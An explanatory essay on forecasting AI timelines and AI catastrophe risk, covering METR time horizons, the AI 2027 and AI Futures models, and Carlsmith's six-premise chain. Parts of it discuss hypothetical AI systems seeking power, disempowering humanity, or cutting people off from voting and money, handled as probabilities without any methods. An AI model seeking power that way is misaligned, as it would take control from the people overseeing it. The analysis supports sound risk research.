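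A forecaster who gives a probability for 2100 can also say which events by 2030 would change it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding such events. Interviewers asked three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk for the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability substantially. An event could lead to further events at later dates, which gives the tree its branches.

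The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters answered all of them, spending about a minute on each. The team used these quick answers, and some from colleagues standing in for the specialists, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the chosen questions, and eleven specialists worried about AI answered some of them too. The survey software prompted people to revise their answers if their chance of extinction was too low to be consistent with the others, as in the example of the accident and the catastrophe.

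Among the events due by 2030, both groups' answers made the same one the most informative. In it, AI systems cut a large number of people off from voting, their money, the internet, free movement, or some kinds of housing or work. The specialists' average chance of extinction was about 17%, and this event would multiply it by 1.9, to about 32%. To calculate the expected change one also needs the chance of the event itself, and 10% is assumed here for illustration. If the event does not happen, the chance of extinction has to fall to

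(0.17 − 0.10 × 0.32) / 0.90 ≈ 0.153

The expected size of the change is then

0.10 × (32 − 17) + 0.90 × (17 − 15.3) ≈ 3 percentage points

The calculation leaves out the direction of the change because rises and falls cancel out on average. If they did not, the forecaster would already expect the forecast to change and should adjust it now. A dramatic event can have a small expected effect if it is very unlikely, because the forecast will barely move if the event does not happen.

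The study uses a related measure, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that a question's answer would remove on average. In the example above, it is about 1.7%. For the superforecasters, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, which scored 6.3%. The best of the popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.3%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

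The comparison makes the interviews look slightly better than it should, because the people who wrote the popular questions were not trying to learn about extinction. With only eight superforecasters, one person's strong opinion could also put a question at the top of the list. More fundamentally, the measure records how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that further research could check this as the answers to the 2030 questions become known. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the chance of extinction given each answer.

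### Sceptics and the concerned

Before the main survey, the same eight superforecasters took part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for it and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The median probability given for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants, all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

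The two sides discussed their reasons at length and looked for the questions due to resolve by 2030 that would most change their minds. Neither moved much towards the other. They estimated that resolving one of the best questions they found would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, also did not materially change either side's views.

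An event can change both groups' forecasts without reducing their disagreement. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.25%. If AI cut people off from voting or their money, that estimate would rise by a factor of about 13, to 3.4%, and the specialists' would rise from 17% to 32%. The gap between the groups would grow from about 17 percentage points to 29, even though the superforecasters' estimate would increase far more in relative terms.

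The sceptics and the concerned participants in the collaboration disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics evidently think serious trouble is possible but would be slow to arrive, so they would learn little from a few quiet years before 2030.

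To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that favours catastrophe by about 208 to one. If warning signs were independent and each was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the sceptic would need to see about eight of them.

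## Extrapolating from measured trends

Some forecasters try to depend less on opinion by extending a measured trend. They take something that has been improving steadily, such as the length of programming task AI can complete, and estimate when it will reach the level at which they expect a milestone to arrive. The forecaster still has to choose the curve that extends the measurements, though past data give some guidance. The threshold is a guess, because the milestone hasn't happened yet and nobody has been able to measure the level at which it occurs.

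An early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which extended trends in computing prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate how much computation developers could use to train an AI in each future year. Her threshold was the amount needed to train a transformative system, which she derived from a guess about how much computation the human brain does. According to a later assessment by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and prices, but she had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Researchers could detect that error from data within a few years, but the brain-based threshold will remain a guess until transformative AI exists.

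### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters now use METR's time horizon more than any other series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at 50% and 80% success rates, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates it.

1. People attempt a set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times.
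3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 in an S shape, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a horizon of eight hours and b = 1. It succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. People sometimes take an eight-hour horizon to mean that the AI works alone for eight hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in a working day. It means neither.

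### Which trend to extend

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original finding that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The best model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. The table projects its horizon one year ahead using three of METR's doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go.

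| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

All three rows use METR's own measurements and an ordinary exponential curve, yet the last forecast is almost five times the first. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised that to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, but within weeks the figure looked too low.

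A faster recent trend could mean that AI is improving faster, or it could result from measuring task difficulty by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. The trend since 2024 therefore begins within the 2-to-30-minute range, which may account for part of its speed.

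The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly by lowering the time horizon estimates for old models and raising those for new ones. The measurements are least certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from just under 3 hours to about 12.

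*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty about the human times affects the trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is fairly reassuring for a forecast of dates, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days each. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would affect the doubling time and that the analysis could not rule out.

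### Benchmark tasks and real work

A doubling time for software tasks may not hold for other kinds of work. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on much longer tasks and on some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, which is harder to do when success is poorly defined or slow to appear.

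*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task horizons predicted from models' ECI scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google have published for real use inside the companies, which are also estimates. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different tasks, and one side is an extrapolation, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. If the ratio stayed at 33, which is about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's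 internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the predicted horizons did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark date won't give the date for real work.

### The timeline model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon, starting at 15 minutes and doubling every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland set the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

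The authors gave a probability of roughly 40% to an exponential curve and about the same to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45, however large n is, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, regardless of the starting point or threshold.

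titotal, who later criticised LEAP's "23% chance", went through the model's code in 2025 and objected to this property above all. The table shows what it does, counting 2,000 working hours to the year and leaving out the further speed-up the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Horizon at the start | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
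| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the exponential curve, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic shifts the forecast by more than two years. On the other curve the shift is eight months, and even an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would become a superhuman coder in under four years. When a Reddit user tried that starting value in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The forecast therefore depends little on the measured horizon.

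The authors gave several reasons for the superexponential curve. One was that the trend had recently sped up, but the evidence for this was only a few data points, and a speed-up could equally be a one-off gain or a move to a faster exponential. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The authors also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, so it counts against the curve. The simulation treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. titotal also fitted several quite different curves to METR's points, each with a plausible justification and each leading to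 a different date.

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, withdrew the argument about release dates, and apologised for a widely shared graph that did not represent the model's typical results. They agreed that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They still thought superexponential growth was a serious possibility. An AI that can do everything people can do has no finite time horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They said that without the assumption of superexponential growth, the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much lower, though still above 10%.

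The argument about infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply, and the forecast date depended on both. The underlying disagreement was about whether to model something for which there is no data. Lifland thinks a forecaster should include every factor that matters, using intuition where there are no measurements, since leaving a factor out is also a guess. One commenter instead defended the model as a check that the authors' picture of the future was consistent with known trends. Another replied that with so many adjustable numbers, one could find a "trend" to match almost any picture. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent.

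### Three ways to date one milestone

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues have since built a new model to forecast a different milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model at first relied on time horizons alone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the forecast could change in three months, with Kokotajlo's median date moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of new data. It had also lowered the threshold from three years of human work to one, as a matter of judgement. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

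By August the AI Futures Project considered this a huge weakness, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two more series, which it calls anchors.

- **Coding speed-up** is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Most of the weight goes here, because the group thinks the threshold is clearer than for the other two.
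- **Revenue** is the yearly sales rate of the leading AI developer. It has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guess what it will be when the Automated Coder arrives.

Each of the three series yields an estimate of the "effective compute" at which the milestone arrives. The same equations then determine when developers will have that much.

Revenue is the best measured of the three but the least direct, because a company can earn more by selling existing abilities to more customers or by devoting more of its computers to serving them. However, revenue is growing so fast that a wrong threshold shifts the forecast only moderately. At sixfold growth a year, within the group's range of five to seven, doubling the revenue threshold delays the milestone by less than five months.

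### Working out the speed-up forecast

The AI Futures Project also gives a simple version of the speed-up method that a reader can check by hand. It assumes that the excess of the speed-up over 1 grows exponentially. A speed-up of 1x means AI makes no difference, so a speed-up of 2x has an excess of 1. If the speed-up is now u, the excess doubles every d months and the threshold is U, the wait is

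d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the speed-up reaches the threshold in May 2028. The other rows change one or two of the inputs.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the excess | Threshold | Wait |
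| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months |

The present speed-up accounts for most of the spread in the wait. Varying it from 1.04x to 4x changes the wait by 31 months, while the doubling times in the table change it by six months and the thresholds by four. Most of the 31 months comes from the low end, because going from 1.04x to 2x means multiplying the excess over 1x by 25. The present speed-up is itself uncertain, since each of these values has some basis.

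The 1.04x is the bottom of a range METR found in a study of AI's effect on software developers. The top of the range, 1.2x, gives a wait of 33 months, so the waits implied by this one study differ by nearly a year. METR thought both figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimated their own productivity. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between these figures.

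The doubling time is even less certain. It comes mainly from comparing that survey with one from about seven months earlier, which had given 1.25x. The excess over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Part of the rise could come from comparing different groups and different averages, since the earlier figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

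The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by employees affects the doubling time only if it has grown. This holds if people always overstate the excess by the same factor. But if the 1.25x was accurate and the true later figure was 2x, the excess would have doubled only twice in seven months, even before the correction for Mythos Preview.

The inputs are also connected, which the table does not show. Someone who believes the speed-up is 1.04x must think the surveys are almost entirely wrong, and so has no reason to take a doubling time from them. The 44-month figure combines one source's estimate of the speed-up with a growth rate that depends on rejecting that source.

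Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that adjusts an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is a pilot with a single task, and it compares the newer model with an older one rather than with no AI, so the forecast also depends on how much Opus 4.6 itself speeds up the work. If Opus 4.6 gave a speed-up of 1.2x over no AI, Fable 5 would bring the total to about 2.2x, and the excess over 1x would have doubled about two and a half times. If Opus 4.6 gave 3x, the excess would have doubled only slightly more than once.

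### Whether agreement among the anchors is evidence

In August the three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project called this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo said it made him a little more confident. He wrote that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer.

The three forecasts use different data and have thresholds in different units, so an error in METR's task set, for example, would not affect the revenue figures. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before setting his inputs for the full one. The forecasts also share every step after the threshold, so if the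 growth of data centres stalls, or the model overstates how fast software improves, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 11 months, which is only slightly better than using one method alone.

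Very close agreement between forecasts can be a warning sign. Three independent estimates with typical errors of 12 months would all fall within three months of one another only about 2% of the time. When forecasts agree more closely than their uncertainty would predict, either they are more accurate than their authors think or a common influence is making them similar.

### The November update

A test of the shared part came within three months, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues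 infer that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Speeding up progress this much is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The agreement among its anchors did not prevent it from underestimating that chance.

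The group forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All members of the group now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

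This forecast draws on several methods. A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Lifland and colleagues also returned to the August model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new acceleration, which gives a median date of February 2027. The median is later if the futures must also match an acceleration of 1.2x in May, because that implies slower growth between May and November than most of those futures have.

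Keeping only the simulated futures that match new evidence is a standard way to update a forecast. It works well if the model is roughly right and the evidence was merely unlikely. Here, fewer than one in 25 simulated futures matched the evidence, even under Kokotajlo's inputs, and the authors could not determine why the model had missed. If the model's structure is at fault, the remaining futures may match November for the wrong reasons and predict February poorly.

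The new figure is also harder to check than a time horizon. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can rerun the analysis of the time-horizon data, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did, but they largely have to trust METR about the twofold acceleration.

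Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that METR's findings bear on how soon AI will automate AI research, but disputes the step after that. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, extending the trend requires computing power to keep growing too. The AI Futures model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything as more of the same research. Many people who expect a long wait disagree, because they think progress in other fields will depend on data collected in those fields, however good AI becomes at AI research. METR studied one company's work on AI, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step.

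## Multiplying a chain of premises

A measured trend can suggest when AI will reach some level of ability. It can't by itself give the chance that the ability leads to a catastrophe, or to machines doing most of the world's work, because other things would have to happen too. Some forecasters list those things, estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps the rule is

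P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

so steps of 50%, 60% and 80% give 24%. The arithmetic is always valid, but the result is the probability of the conclusion only if the steps together guarantee it and nothing else leads to it. Every figure after the first also has to be conditional, which is hard to do well. The forecaster has to imagine a world in which several uncertain things have already come true, and then ask what would probably happen next.

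### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is about losing control of AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, with disastrous results. His estimate concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

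| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
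| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, here, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not mean extinction.

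Carlsmith allows a 20% chance that incentives are weak because collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks. His 40% for alignment difficulty reflects his hope that training against visible power-seeking would help a lot and that testing would catch many problems before deployment. He also gives disempowerment 40%, because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from losing control of everything.

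He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. With low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

### Ten steps to cheap AGI

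In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to perform nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) interpreted this definition as requiring deployment at scale by 2043, and multiplied the probabilities of ten steps.

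| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier ones |
| --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
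| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give about 1.1%, and the five conditions for avoiding trouble, which together have a 38% chance, lower that to 0.4%. So even someone who expects two decades of peace, prosperity and light regulation would get only about 1.1% if the other values stayed the same.

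#### The $25 an hour

The premise with the lowest probability in the chain is also the one based on the most measurement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that today's computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. That leaves a thousandfold gap, so a machine could compete with human wages only if its software needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

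They think there is an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale gives about a 17% chance that AGI will need a thousandth or less, close to their 16%. On the same curve, a hundredfold gap would give 26%, a tenfold gap 37%, and no gap 50%.

The cost of AI has been falling much faster than the hardware forecast alone suggests. If the trends that Genewein and colleagues assumed hold, a fixed piece of AI work will cost about a millionfold less after ten years, which would be more than enough to close a gap of 100,000. This is consistent with the hardware forecast, because its factor of 100 covers only hardware. Computers also match people at many measurable visual tasks with vastly less computation than the brain estimate implies for the brain's visual areas, which is a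 reason to doubt that the brain is the right yardstick.

The 16% therefore looks too low, though the falling cost of work that AI can already do doesn't establish the cost of work it can't do yet. If the cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Software that needed so little computation would also need fewer chips, so the 46% for chips and power should rise too. If both steps were certain, the total would be 5.4%, which is more than thirteen times the published figure but still below the judges' range.

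### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to such chains is that people fill them with unconditional probabilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a project has to pass six stages, and there is an even chance that the person running it is very good at the job. A good manager passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and a bad one with a probability of 10%. Before the project starts, every stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is

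0.50 × 0.90⁶ + 0.50 × 0.10⁶ ≈ 0.27

because passing the first stage is strong evidence of a good manager. The correct value for the second stage is 82%, for the third 89%, and for each of the rest about 90%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accuses Carlsmith of something like this. His example of the error is the forecaster Nate Silver's calculation that Donald Trump had little chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Soares argues that if the first few steps on someone's list happen, whoever wrote the list was probably right about something important, and the later steps should become much more likely.

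Carlsmith agrees that this can happen, and says he had been thinking of raising his probability for disempowerment because worlds with $1 trillion of damage may tend to be worlds where things go completely wrong. But he argues that some arguments do require many separate things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he says, multiplying small numbers is the right response. If the steps share a cause, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, he would make that cause a premise. He also sees little connection between the technical difficulty of alignment and how soon APS systems arrive or how well governments respond. He adds in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires.

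Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves and say it doesn't apply to their estimates. They assume that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world does today, so their 46% is well above their unconditional estimate. Conditioning can also lower an estimate. They think inventing AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because rival countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs.

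The steps in their chain all depend on when someone invents the algorithms, and this common cause is harder to handle. Engineers would have 15 years to cut costs and build robots if the invention came in 2028, but only one if it came in 2042. Success at each step is evidence that the invention came early, which should raise the probabilities of the steps that follow. The authors give one number per step, so it is hard to tell how far they allowed for this.

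### How many steps

Soares also objects that the number of steps in a chain can largely determine the final probability. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

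Comparing the two chains supports him. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six values is 61%, and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten is 58%. Ten steps at Carlsmith's mean would give 0.7%, and six steps at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' mean would give 3.6%. The chains are about different events, so their totals needn't agree, but most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and the other chain's 0.4% comes from the number of steps, and very little from the probability assigned to each.

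Length shouldn't matter if the values are right. Someone who splits a 50% step into two equal parts has to give each part 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50. A forecaster can therefore test a chain by regrouping it and estimating again. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, where he drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three:

| | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment amounting to catastrophe | Product |
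| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 4.6% |
| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

Carlsmith's total hardly changes in the short version. It should have gone up a little, because the short version also counts catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, but the difference is within rounding. He admits that he was too used to thinking in six premises for the comparison to be much of a check.

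Soares then assigned values to all six premises (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%), and his total fell from 77% to 69%. The two sets of answers are inconsistent. He gave strong incentives 100%, so assuming them shouldn't change his other estimates, yet his value for alignment difficulty dropped from 95% to 90%. He had also given the last three premises 95% as a group, but his separate values for them multiply to 90%. Some of the drop is rounding, because he was choosing values off the cuff in steps of five points. He takes the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself.

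An eight-point change is still small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Regrouping the premises can show that a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent, but these two people disagree about AI under any grouping.

### Other routes to the same end

Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. By the law of total probability, those cases belong in the overall figure, and he adds a percentage point or two for them. Soares would add more, but Carlsmith points out that nearly every scenario of AI taking over includes great damage and a loss of human power, so few could happen if the later premises were false.

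The weakest part of the ten-step chain is the assumption that every step is necessary. For example, an AGI invented in 2030 could take ten years to learn a trade, as a person might, and still be ready by 2043, so learning faster than people would be helpful but not required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they chose generic steps to avoid ruling out alternatives, and that their one opinionated assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary silicon chips.

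A reader can also restate a chain of premises as the probability that disaster won't happen. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one objector points out that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none before 2070, which seemed to them an awful lot of confidence. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument in terms of survival by listing ways humanity could be safe, any one of which is enough, and gets 95%. This is not an independent check, because it is the same calculation subtracted from 100%.

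Soares suggests starting from things humanity needs in order to survive, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. Someone trying to look moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same habit of choosing middling values now produces a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could perhaps solve an easy problem. The objection about omitted routes therefore applies to chains that end in survival as much as to chains that end in disaster.

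Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 timelines, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe biases estimates downwards. He would rather ask how humanity might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. By that standard, getting through one dangerous decade does not count as success if the next is just as dangerous.

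### What other people put into the chain

Carlsmith invited others to supply their own probabilities for the premises. The reviewers included Soares, Lifland, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views, and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Carlsmith, reports the group's medians.

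| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
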